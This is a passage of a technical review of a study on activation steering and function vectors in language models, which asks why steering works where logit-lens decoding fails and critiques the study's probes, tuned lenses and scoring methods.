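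If the subtraction does remove the output vocabulary, the vectors evidently steer well without it. This gives the instruction view only limited support, because the prompts that Nadaf steers also name the task and can supply what the subtraction removed. The vector for capitals might then carry little more than a signal to answer at once instead of describing the city, which is a much less specific instruction than "name the capital".

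### Different tasks with the same answers

The vectors in the study by Todd and colleagues usually have to convey the task themselves, because the prompts don't name it. When they added the antonym vector to "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J produced the antonym of the word within five tokens 61.1% of the time, and never did so without the vector. Even after a prompt that called for a synonym, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. The vector for French made GPT-J translate the word and sometimes continue in French.

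The best evidence that these vectors contain more than a set of likely answers comes from pairs of tasks with the same possible answers. In one task the model must give the next item in a sequence, and in another the previous item. Both use sequences such as days, months, letters and numbers, so the possible answers are practically the same and can't be what distinguishes the two tasks' vectors. When Todd and colleagues added the "next" vector at layer 9 of GPT-J, the model answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "a" for "z" and 22 for 21. With the "previous" vector it answered "Saturday", "y" and 20.

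Adding a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the input, also couldn't produce the next day for all seven days of the week. Without steering, GPT-J usually repeats the input on these prompts, so to replace "Sunday" with "Monday", the score of "Monday" would have to rise more than that of "Sunday". Likewise, "Tuesday" would have to gain more than "Monday", and so on through the week. "Sunday" would then have to gain more than "Saturday", and therefore more than itself, which is impossible.

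Todd and colleagues also tried arithmetic on function vectors. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Combining the three vectors should give a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last:

$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

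On GPT-J, this combined vector produced the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the fourth task and 32% for ten demonstrations in the prompt. The vectors for the capital of the first item and the capital of the last item again share their possible answers, so this result suggests that "which item" and "what to do with it" are partly separate components of a function vector. The result doesn't hold for all tasks and models. Combined vectors on GPT-J reached only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French, and on Llama 2 13B the combined vector for capitals reached 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted one.

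### Steering in other settings

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) studies a task with a much wider range of answers, predicting missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript programs. A type annotation states what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a dictionary, and programmers can define their own types. Lucchetti and Guha took programs for which a model predicted the missing annotation correctly, then made edits that didn't change what the program does, such as renaming variables or removing other annotations, until the model got it wrong. In one case, renaming the variable "config" to "__tmp0" changed the prediction from the correct "dict" to "Repository", a type the model had made up.

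They then subtracted the average activation on the edited programs from the average on the originals to get one vector for each layer, and added the vectors at five adjacent layers. On TypeScript, this corrected 50–60% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model, when they used all kinds of edit, and up to 80% when they only renamed types. Each test set had 100 programs that the model got wrong without steering, and no type was the answer to more than four of them. A push towards any single type could therefore have corrected at most four programs.

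Vectors from TypeScript also improved predictions in Python, and vice versa, which suggests that they don't depend on the syntax of one language. Worked examples in the prompt hardly helped on the same programs. But these vectors differ from the usual function vectors because they come from the contrast between programs that the model handles correctly and programs that it gets wrong. The right type may have remained a strong candidate after the edit, and the vectors may only undo the edit's effect. When a model predicts a vague type such as "any", steering doesn't make the prediction more precise.

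The other case is backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries again. According to Nadaf, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, a 2025 paper by Ward and colleagues, noted that steering vectors from base models don't project to backtracking tokens at early and middle layers. If so, unreadable steering vectors aren't confined to tasks with one-word answers. However, Nadaf gives the observation only one line, and it doesn't show what the vectors contain.

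### Whether an unreadable vector could still hold an answer

An incoherent projection isn't by itself evidence that a vector carries an instruction. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions decode to an arbitrary mix of tokens, so a noise vector would look equally incoherent. An unreadable vector may also contain an answer. Suppose the later layer in the toy model added $2t$ to "cold" whatever the input. The steering vector would still project to zero on every word and turn "hot" into "cold", but it would carry the answer "cold" in a form that has no effect through the unembedding until the later layer converts it.

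The two versions of the toy model give different outputs when the input changes. For "up", the original version gives "down", while the altered one gives "cold" again. Real function vectors resemble the original version, because the same vector yields "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. This is the main reply to the objection, and it doesn't rely on the projection.

This reply is incomplete, because a vector might raise the scores of all capital cities equally, whether directly or through later layers, while the model's existing associations put "Paris" first when the prompt is about France. One vector would then produce many correct answers without making later layers compute anything specific to the input. This is a serious possibility because the capitals vector performed well when rebuilt from its top 100 tokens.

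It can be checked against the change in each token's log-probability. A fixed push adds the same amount to a token's score on every prompt, and the softmax then subtracts one constant from all tokens. The same tokens would therefore gain most on every prompt, and if the push were purely direct, they would be the ones to which the vector decodes. Todd and colleagues measured these changes in GPT-J and found a different pattern:

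| Task and input | Tokens that gained most | Tokens to which the vector decodes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, South Africa | "Pret" +4.7, "Johannes" +4.2, "Dur" +4.0 | "London" +1.3, "Moscow" +1.1, "Paris" +1.0 |
| Capital, Syria | "Damascus" +4.9, "Tart" +4.2, "Raqqa" +4.1 | "London" +2.2, "Moscow" +2.1, "Paris" +2.1 |
| Antonym, static | "evolving" +4.0, "flexible" +3.8, "polymorph" +3.7 | "counterpart" +0.4, "destroy" +0.2, "lesser" −0.3 |

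The largest gains went to words that fit the particular input, such as "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", for South Africa. The vector's own top tokens rose only a little for capitals and barely moved for antonyms. The direct effect is the same for South Africa and Syria, so under the equation for the total effect, the difference between them comes from how later layers respond.

The French vector shows the same thing in a case the model gets wrong. GPT-J failed to translate "wolf" even with the vector, but the token that gained most was "lou", the start of the correct answer, "loup". A measure that counts only right answers would miss this effect.

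These few examples come from three tasks on one model, with vectors made from attention heads. Nadaf reports no comparable measurement for mean-difference vectors, so the evidence that those carry instructions is weaker. The examples suggest that the instruction may be vaguer than the name of the task. For South Africa, the vector promoted Johannesburg and Durban along with Pretoria, and for Syria it promoted Raqqa and Aleppo along with Damascus, as if its effect were closer to "name a city in this country".

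The gains also don't show where "Pretoria" came from. Later layers may look it up only once the vector is present. Or the unsteered activations may already contain it in a form that the unembedding can't read, in which case the vector only causes later layers to output it.

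## The view that the information is present but the logit lens misses it

If the unsteered activations contain "Pretoria", the logit lens may miss it because it decodes intermediate layers with a matrix that fits only the final layer. A better decoder should then be able to find the answer, or at least the task.

The claim that the information is "present" needs a limit, though, because a decoder can supply knowledge of its own. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains enough information to determine "Paris", because it names France. A decoder with a built-in table of capitals could output "Paris" wherever it could recognise the country. A successful reading is informative only if the decoder adds little knowledge. The logit lens adds none, while the decoders researchers have tried in its place add varying amounts.

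### Different coordinates at different layers

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has four entries. The unembedding uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome", and ignores the other two. A middle layer represents France's capital as (0, 0, 1, 0) and Italy's as (0, 0, 0, 1), so the logit lens gives both words a score of zero for both countries. A later layer adds (1, 0, −1, 0) for France and (0, 1, 0, −1) for Italy. The results are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so the correct capital now gets the higher score for each country. The middle layer already contained the answer, and a decoder that moved the last two entries to the first two would have found it.

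Layers only add to the residual stream, but this doesn't keep information in the same place. If the later layers together add $(R - I)h_\ell$, where $R$ is a rotation and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, then

$$h_L = h_\ell + (R - I)\,h_\ell = R\,h_\ell$$

and the final vector is a rotated copy of the earlier one.

Real models seem to do something similar. Belrose and colleagues measured how the entries of the residual stream vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B. After removing two entries with very high variance, they found that the patterns at two layers grow steadily less alike as the layers get further apart. They also report that the pattern often changes sharply at the final layer, the one the unembedding fits.

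They also found that the logit lens is biased. An unbiased lens could be wrong about individual words, but over many texts it would give each token the same average probability as the model's final output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, not only the early ones. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. A low logit lens score is therefore weak evidence that an answer is absent, particularly as early as layer 4, where the capitals vector works best on Llama base.

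### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Information could also escape the lens by lying in directions to which the unembedding gives very little weight. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of taking a matrix apart, makes this precise. It provides a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the residual stream such that the token scores for a vector $h$ are

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(h \cdot v_i)\,u_i$$

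Each $u_i$ is a fixed pattern of scores over the vocabulary, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is how much the unembedding scales direction $v_i$. A vector can have a very large component along a direction with a tiny $\sigma_i$ and still hardly change any token's score. Later layers use other matrices, so they could still read that direction.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the Llama 2 models and called them "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of the 5,120 directions. Cancedda suspected that models use the dark directions for information that has to persist over long stretches of text without disturbing the next word. That description would also fit a function vector.

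The experiments suggested a different role. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, and when no earlier position is relevant, it usually puts most of it on the first token of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the perceptron in layer 3 writes a large, almost entirely dark vector at that token, which attracts this attention. Predictions got much worse when Cancedda removed the dark part of the first token's residual stream. Swapping the dark parts between different texts, which changes every position except the first, made them only slightly worse.

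Researchers add function vectors at the last position, where the dark directions evidently contain little that the model needs for ordinary text. Those directions are therefore unlikely to contain the answers, but they still might, because Cancedda measured average performance on 405 passages of web text, which could miss a signal that matters only for particular tasks. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) has since applied the method to text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole passages.

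One could easily calculate how much of a function vector lies in directions that the unembedding weights only weakly. Nadaf doesn't report this, but suggests that some vectors act in a subspace "orthogonal" to the unembedding, meaning that the unembedding gives those directions no weight. This is unlikely to be literally true, because the unembedding of Llama-3.1-8B scores about 128,000 tokens from a vector with only 4,096 entries, so it probably gives every direction at least some weight.

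### Task vectors that name their task

Hendel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the logit lens can miss what a vector contains. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for their French-to-English task vector include "English", "equivalent" and "translate". The vector for giving the previous letter of the alphabet decodes to tokens including "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words appeared in the prompts, so the model must have inferred a description of the task from the examples.

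Vectors from the other two models in their comparison mostly don't decode to such descriptions. In Pythia 12B, the French-to-English vector decodes to "in", "and" and "m", and the vector for capitals decodes to "the", "in", "a" and a series of single letters. GPT-J's vectors tend to decode to possible answers, such as "London" and "Paris" for capitals or "getting" and "storing" for "-ing" forms, but its French-to-English vector decodes to "other", "name" and "the".

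Yet the vectors that decode to nothing relevant work just as well. When Hendel and colleagues patched the French-to-English vectors into runs without demonstrations, accuracy was 0.68 on Pythia 12B and 0.66 on GPT-J, but only 0.54 on LLaMA 13B, the one model whose vector decodes to words naming the task. The Pythia vector must contain the task in some form, since replacing a single activation with it was enough to make the model translate.

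This comparison has a narrow basis. Hendel and colleagues show decoded tokens for only four of their 18 tasks, and their vectors aren't differences like Nadaf's. The information the lens misses in Pythia is also the task, not the answer to a particular question, so the result fits the instruction view equally well.

### A lens with a learned translation

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both drift and bias. It translates each layer's activation before applying the ordinary logit lens:

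$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The logit lens sets the contribution of the later layers to zero, and the vector $b_\ell$ replaces that zero with a learned constant. The matrix $A_\ell$ can stretch, rotate and mix the entries, so in the toy model above it could move the last two entries to the first two. In a model whose hidden vectors have 4,096 entries, $A_\ell$ contains about 16.8 million numbers per layer.

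Belrose and colleagues chose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's final distribution for text $x$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the lens's distribution is from it. They trained on about 65 million tokens of ordinary text. The target is whatever the model will output, right or wrong, which gives the translation little reason to learn facts that the model doesn't express. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens on all the models they tested. On one GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did.

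They also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed one direction at a time from the activations and measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. The two changes were strongly correlated (0.89), and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. But removing even the directions with the least influence on the lens had a small effect on the model, so the model may use some information that the tuned lens doesn't read.

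The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which limits how well it can answer Nadaf's question. A perfect tuned lens would give that output at every layer, so if an unsteered model isn't going to output "Paris", the lens won't either, even if the activations contain it. Real tuned lenses are imperfect and can pick up predictions that the model later drops, though they aren't trained to. For example, when Belrose and colleagues gave models incorrect demonstrations, the tuned lens at some intermediate layer was usually more accurate than the model's final output.

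### Nadaf's diagonal version

Nadaf used a simpler translation, which gives each entry its own factor and offset:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Such a map is called diagonal because its matrix has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. It has 8,192 parameters per layer on Llama and Mistral. Nadaf trained it on about 8,176 activations from the study's own unsteered prompts to bring each one as close as possible to the final-layer activation for the same prompt.

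This tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps. For first letters on Llama instruct, top-10 accuracy rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just past the threshold. In the other 13 cases, it fell by 0.005 on average. On Llama base, accuracy for capitals was 0.056 with either lens. Nadaf concludes that a difference in coordinates doesn't explain the gaps.

But this result was almost guaranteed. The translation is meant to reproduce the final-layer activation of the unsteered run, and in all of these cases the logit lens also fails at the final layer. A perfect translation would therefore have closed none of the gaps, so the one that did close must have closed because the translation was inaccurate.

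The choice of a diagonal map is a separate problem, because its failure is a weaker negative result than the failure of a full map. Every diagonal map is also a full map whose off-diagonal entries are zero. If the best full map can't decode an answer, then no diagonal map can, but a full map may succeed where every diagonal map fails. Nadaf argues the opposite, calling the diagonal map conservative and its failure a stronger negative result because it can't rotate the coordinates.

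The toy model is such a case. The entry for "Paris" is 0 for both France and Italy, so multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0, and the offset adds the same amount for both. No diagonal map could distinguish the two countries, although a full map would decode both answers perfectly. A diagonal map is a cautious choice for claiming that an answer is present, because it has little capacity to learn the answers itself, but it makes the test weaker for claiming that an answer is absent.

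Nadaf's other measurements suggest that the translations had little effect. They reduced the squared distance to the final activation by an average of 24.9% on Mistral, 10.8% on Llama and 2.8% on Gemma. Nadaf takes the small figure for Gemma to mean that its intermediate activations are nearly in the right coordinates already, but it could equally mean that a diagonal map can't correct the mismatch. In all six models the reduction was smaller in earlier layers, which should need the most correction if drift accumulates with distance from the final layer, as Belrose and colleagues found.

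Translation slightly lowered the average top-10 accuracy on five of the six models, for example from 0.026 to 0.022 on Llama base. Nadaf attributes this to the training objective, squared distance, which gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. These directions may have little to do with the answer. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing output distributions instead of activations.

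### A probe trained on the right answers

Nadaf's other check used a probe, a small two-layer neural network that takes an activation and scores every token in the vocabulary. The probe was trained to predict the correct answer rather than the model's output, so unlike a tuned lens, it can learn to find an answer that the unsteered model wasn't about to give. Nadaf trained a probe for each task at every other layer of each model, using 80% of the task's inputs, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

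A probe like this can also succeed without reading anything specific from the activation, for example by learning which answers are common. To detect this, Nadaf used a method that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 and trained an identical control probe on shuffled labels, so that "France" might be paired with "Lima". Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control's. A task counts as decodable if the probe's top-10 accuracy is at least 0.10 and its selectivity at least 0.05. By this rule, the probe decoded five of the ten cases that were steerable but not decodable by the logit lens:

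| Model | Task | Logit lens | Probe | Control | Selectivity | Probe's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | +0.57 | 38 of 42 |
| Llama base | Country capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | +0.27 | 2 of 32 |
| Llama base | Hypernym | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | +0.26 | 6 of 32 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | +0.18 | 32 of 32 |
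| Mistral instruct | Country capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | +0.11 | 32 of 32 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | +0.02 | 28 of 32 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | +0.01 | 12 of 32 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 | 42 of 42 |
| Llama base | Object colour | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 | 4 of 32 |
| Mistral instruct | Object colour | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 | 32 of 32 |

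The best result is for first letters on Gemma instruct. Since many words share a first letter, the probe could learn each letter from some words and recognise it in others, and it did this much better than the control. The activations clearly contain something about spelling that the logit lens misses. But they may encode how a word is spelled, in which case the probe could learn to extract the first letter without the model having singled it out.

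The same applies to hypernyms on Llama base, which the probe decoded best at layer 6. To label "dog" correctly, the probe only has to learn that activations resembling those for "cat" and "horse" go with "animal". Selectivity rules out memorised labels and lucky guesses, but it can't show whether the model or the probe did the categorising.

The two results for capitals are harder to interpret. Nadaf used 90 countries, so the test set should contain 18, each in eight wordings. If so, the probe's 0.118 on Mistral instruct is 17 correct examples out of 144. Getting two countries right in every wording would give 16. The +0.27 on Llama base corresponds to about five countries. Nadaf considers effects of this size robust for 80 to 150 test examples, but eight wordings of the same question aren't independent examples.

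### When the probe fails

Nadaf calls the five remaining cases the strongest form of the claim, because no decoder in the study could recover the answer. This isn't persuasive, because the probe misses answers that weaker decoders find. On Gemma base, the logit lens has a top-10 accuracy of 0.933 for capitals and 0.800 for plurals, while the probe has 0.000 for both. Under Nadaf's rule, applied to all the results, the probe fails on 41 of the 61 task-model combinations that the logit lens decodes.

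The likely reason, which Nadaf doesn't mention, is how the test divides the inputs. Holding out France usually means holding out "Paris" as well, because no other country has the same capital. The probe then never receives "Paris" as a correct answer during training and only learns to give it a lower score. It can't learn when to choose "Paris", however clearly the activation represents it. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because it uses the model's unembedding, which was trained on vast amounts of text containing "Paris".

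The results across tasks support this explanation. The probe does well on first letters and hypernyms, where many inputs share an answer, and badly on plurals, past tenses and capitalised words, where almost every input has a different answer. Its partial success with capital cities on Llama base may come from names that begin with the same token, such as "San".

The control has a related flaw. Nadaf randomly assigned each input a label from the task's answers. If these draws were independent, about 55% of the held-out countries would receive a capital that also occurs as a label in training. On tasks with distinct answers, the control would then be easier than the real task, and selectivity would be too low. On Llama base, the control does score higher than the real probe on plurals (0.146 against 0.056).

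Three of the five undecoded cases involve the object-colour task, which has the opposite problem. It has only about eight possible answers, so all of them fit in a top-10 list. A probe that always ranked those eight colours first would get nearly every example right without using the activation. The control's accuracy of 0.88 to 0.99 shows that this strategy works, and it leaves almost no room for the real probe to do better. The measure therefore can't show whether a probe decodes the object's colour or just ranks the same eight colours first every time. Checking only the highest-scored colour would have been a better test.

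Nadaf recognises that the high scores for colours come from guessing, and uses the control to avoid claiming that the probe decoded them. But Nadaf treats the lack of selectivity as evidence that the activations contain no information about an object's colour. This doesn't follow, because the probe's selectivity is also negative (−0.08) on Gemma base, where the logit lens finds an acceptable colour in its top ten for 72.9% of examples.

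The remaining cases are synonyms on Mistral instruct and first letters on Llama base. Synonyms may have the same problem as capitals, since most words have their own synonyms. The first-letter result on Llama base is better evidence that the information is absent, because the same test detected first letters in the other five models. However, steering was also weakest there, with a best accuracy of 0.46, so the model may be poor at the task itself.

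### Newer decoders

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduce the Jacobian lens, which addresses the main weakness of the logit lens more directly by including the average response of the later layers. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the Jacobian lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

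Such a lens might well decode function vectors that look like nonsense under the logit lens. But because it averages over contexts, it would presumably capture what later layers do with the capitals vector in general, not what they do with it for France in particular, so it would be more likely to yield "capital" or a list of cities than "Paris" alone. Nadaf's study doesn't include the Jacobian lens, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied it to function vectors. The test should be feasible, because Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

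A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. In *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), Kharlapenko and colleagues passed task vectors directly through sparse autoencoders. In Gemma 1 2B, this gave more than ten active features per vector on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. They then developed a cleaning procedure that removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the model's predictions.

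Some of the remaining features were what they call task-execution features, which are active in ordinary text where the model is about to carry out the task. An antonym feature, for example, responds to phrases like "hot and cold". This is good evidence that task vectors contain information that a suitable decoder can read. But that information is about the task, not the answer, so the evidence supports the instruction view as much as the view that the logit lens misses something. The two views conflict only over whether the activations also contain "cold" before the later layers have run.

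Nadaf cites another study of sparse autoencoders as a parallel to the gap between steering and decoding. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored each feature in two ways, both using the tokens that the logit lens decodes from it. The input score is high if the feature is active on text that matches those tokens. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes the model write text that matches them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. Nadaf adds that high input and output scores rarely occur together.

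This difference between what a feature detects and what it causes isn't the one Nadaf found. In Arad and colleagues' study, the features that steered best were those whose logit-lens tokens correctly predicted their effect. This doesn't contradict Nadaf's result, because the study looked at single features in Gemma 2 models and its scores favour features with a readable effect. A feature that worked through later layers, without directly promoting related words, would get a low output score however useful it was.

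*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't necessarily the best for steering it. But features that resembled the direction of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so a direction that is good for detecting a behaviour can still be a useful guide to steering it. Like Arad and colleagues' work, this concerns individual features, not function vectors.

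Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in words, which Nadaf didn't try. Such a decoder could give much richer descriptions than a list of tokens, but it could also add facts from its own training. If it output "Paris" from an unsteered activation, researchers would have to rule out that it had detected only France in the activation and supplied the capital itself.

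## How far the gap depends on the way it was measured

Part of the gap between steering and the logit lens comes from how Nadaf computed the two scores, although researchers looking for a better decoder assume that the gap reflects something inside the model. The scores come from different runs, count different kinds of answer as correct and involve different amounts of tuning. Nobody seems to have published a critique of the study on these grounds, but its revised version includes enough accuracy figures for a reader to count the results again.

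### Steered accuracy and unsteered lens readings

Let $S$ be the accuracy of steered runs, $U$ the accuracy of unsteered runs, and $D$ the lens's top-10 accuracy on the unsteered runs. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$S - D = (S - U) + (U - D)$$

The difference $S - U$ is what the vector adds, with the same scoring on both sides. The difference $U - D$ compares two ways of scoring the unsteered model and has nothing to do with steering. Subtracting the published figures gives both parts for the ten combinations that were steerable but not decodable, with $S$ averaged over templates:

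| Model | Task | Unsteered accuracy $U$ | Lens $D$ | Gain from steering $S-U$ | Scoring difference $U-D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Country capital | 0.08 | 0.056 | +0.585 | +0.024 |
| Llama base | Object colour | 0.03 | 0.024 | +0.327 | +0.006 |
| Llama base | Hypernym | 0.04 | 0.023 | +0.045 | +0.017 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colour | 0.06 | 0.059 | +0.515 | +0.001 |
| Mistral instruct | Country capital | 0.02 | 0.056 | +0.245 | −0.036 |
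| Mistral instruct | Object colour | 0.02 | 0.071 | +0.668 | −0.051 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 0.09 | 0.091 | +0.277 | −0.001 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.17 | 0.000 | +0.187 | +0.170 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.27 | 0.047 | +0.507 | +0.223 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 0.41 | 0.081 | +0.338 | +0.329 |

In seven of the ten combinations, the unsteered model scores below 0.10 and the lens scores within about five percentage points of it. The lens output is roughly what the unsteered model would produce, so most of the gap is the gain from steering. The other three combinations all involve first letters.

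Any method that gets a model to correctly answer a question it would otherwise get wrong can produce such a gap. Five demonstrations in the prompt raise Llama base's accuracy on capitals to 0.84, while the lens score for bare prompts is 0.056. In eight of the ten combinations, accuracy with demonstrations exceeds 0.10, so by the same comparison these tasks would be "promptable but not decodable". This comparison alone doesn't show that demonstrations act through a channel the unembedding can't read.

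The lens can still succeed where the unsteered model fails, because it gets credit if an acceptable answer is among ten candidates at any layer. Excluding sentiment flip, unsteered accuracy is below 0.10 in 24 combinations, and the lens passes its threshold in 16 of them. On Gemma base, for instance, the unsteered model names an acceptable colour for only 9% of prompts, but the lens finds one for 72.9%. The lens's failures therefore show that the answer wasn't even a leading candidate for the next word.

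### One token or five

Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the text the model writes, which is up to five tokens long (three for first letters). The lens counts as correct only if the answer's first token is among its top ten right after the prompt. If a steered model describes a bear as "usually dark brown", steering is correct, but the lens would need "brown" in its top ten at the position where the model is about to write "usually".

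This matters most for first letters, where the answer is a single character that can easily turn up by accident. Suppose a model continues "The first letter of snake is" with "the same as". That isn't an answer, but it contains an "s". If a given letter makes up a share $p$ of ordinary text, the chance of finding it at least once among $n$ letters is about

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Three tokens might contain 12 letters. If each letter has about a 6% chance of being "s", the chance that at least one of them is "s" is 52%. For "b", at about 1.5% per letter, it is 17%. A model that only repeated the word "snake" would always be right for "s".

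These figures assume that the check ignores case, but it may not. On Llama base, one template of the capitalise task scored 0.00 at every setting, which would be surprising if repeating the word in lowercase counted as correct. If the check is case-sensitive and the stored answers are capitals, as in the one example Nadaf gives, accidental matches should be much rarer.

The choice of token could also lower the lens score for first letters. Tokenizers usually have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space before it. After "The first letter of apple is", a model would produce the version with the space, but Nadaf checked the lens output for the version without it. The lens score could therefore miss a correct letter that the model was about to write. This would help explain the result on Llama base, where 17% of unsteered answers contain the right letter but the lens never ranks it in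 the top ten. Whatever the cause, the 91-point gap on Llama instruct, the largest in the study, is poor evidence about the model's internal representations.

On other tasks, scoring by the first token favors the lens. A reversed word such as "elppa" probably splits into several tokens, so the lens is scored only on the first one, while the steered model has to produce the whole word. The same is probably true of long words in capitals.

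### Best template or average template

The matrix that shows ten steerable-only combinations and three decodable-only ones appears to use each task's best template, although the study's rule for steerability uses the mean over all eight. A later table also gives best-template steering scores, although it describes them as means across templates.

Applying the stated rule to the published means changes the matrix considerably:

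| | Best template (as published) | Mean over templates (recount) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable only | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable only | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

The combination that stops being steerable-only is hypernyms on Llama base. The decodable-only group grows from three to eight:

| Model | Task | Lens, best layer | Steered, mean | Steered, best template |
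|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Reverse word | 0.113 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| Gemma base | Reverse word | 0.163 | 0.085 | 0.34 |
| Mistral base | Reverse word | 0.138 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Mistral instruct | Reverse word | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.06 |
| Mistral instruct | Capitalise | 0.333 | 0.088 | 0.26 |
| Llama base | Sentiment flip | 1.000 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| Mistral base | Sentiment flip | 0.417 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
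| Mistral instruct | Sentiment flip | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.16 |

The nine-to-eight split does little to undermine the claim that steering and decoding diverge mainly in one direction, because most of the eight cases are weak. The three sentiment-flip scores come from the separate two-way measure, where even guessing would easily pass the threshold. The four reverse-word scores are close to the threshold and may be partly due to the credit for opening fragments. Only the capitalise task on Mistral instruct is a clear example of what Nadaf originally predicted, an answer that the lens can decode but the vector usually can't elicit.

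The recount is also biased against steering, because it compares average steering scores with lens scores that seem to come from the best template. The published matrix seems to use the best template for both. The six lens scores for capitals correspond to 5, 30, 84, 74, 27 and 5 countries out of 90. Averages over eight templates would be multiples of 1/720, and all six would rarely match whole numbers of countries after rounding. The scores for plurals and past tenses, also with 90 pairs each, fit the same pattern.

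Comparing average steering scores with average lens scores would require lens scores for each template. But averaging can only lower the lens scores, so at least nine combinations would still be steerable but not decodable, and at most eight would be decodable but not steerable.

### Choosing the best setting

Steering also benefits from a wider search. The roughly 98,000 configurations per model imply eight steering strengths at each of 16 layers, so a template's score is the best of about 128 settings. For the logit lens, only the layer can vary. Nadaf also picked the best steering setting using the same 50 inputs used to compute the reported accuracy, which tends to inflate it.

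If a vector's true accuracy were 5% at every setting, each setting would still have about a 4% chance of scoring above 0.10, which takes at least six correct answers out of 50. If the 128 settings were independent, at least one would almost certainly score that high. They aren't independent, because they share the same inputs and neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation must be smaller. It could explain a score like the 0.12 for reversed words on Llama base, which is six out of 50, but not the best-template scores of the ten steerable-only combinations, which start at 0.40.

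The wider search matters more for anyone who wants to use these vectors. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested several steering methods, including function vectors, on models that earlier work hadn't covered and found that the methods' performance varied widely. A best-case score on one model and template is therefore weak evidence of how well a vector will work elsewhere.

### Tables that disagree

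The study counts ten steerable-only combinations in the main matrix and 14 in the tuned-lens analysis. Both have 68 steerable combinations and four that aren't, but the logit lens decodes 61 of the 72 in the main matrix and 56 in the tuned-lens analysis.

The sentiment-flip task may explain the difference between the two versions. If the tuned-lens analysis scored this task by the answer's first token, like every other task, most of its six combinations would no longer count as decodable. Five of those six are steerable by their best template. The versions differ by four steerable combinations and one that isn't steerable, which fits this explanation if the lens still passed on one model. The four extra cases would then come from the change of measure and wouldn't be new examples of the gap.

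The tables also contradict the claim that steering scores at least as high as the lens on every model for every task except sentiment flip. Besides the two reverse-word cases, there are four more exceptions, all on the Mistral models:

| Model | Task | Lens, best layer | Steered, best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | English to Spanish | 1.000 | 0.92 |
| Mistral instruct | English to Spanish | 0.989 | 0.90 |
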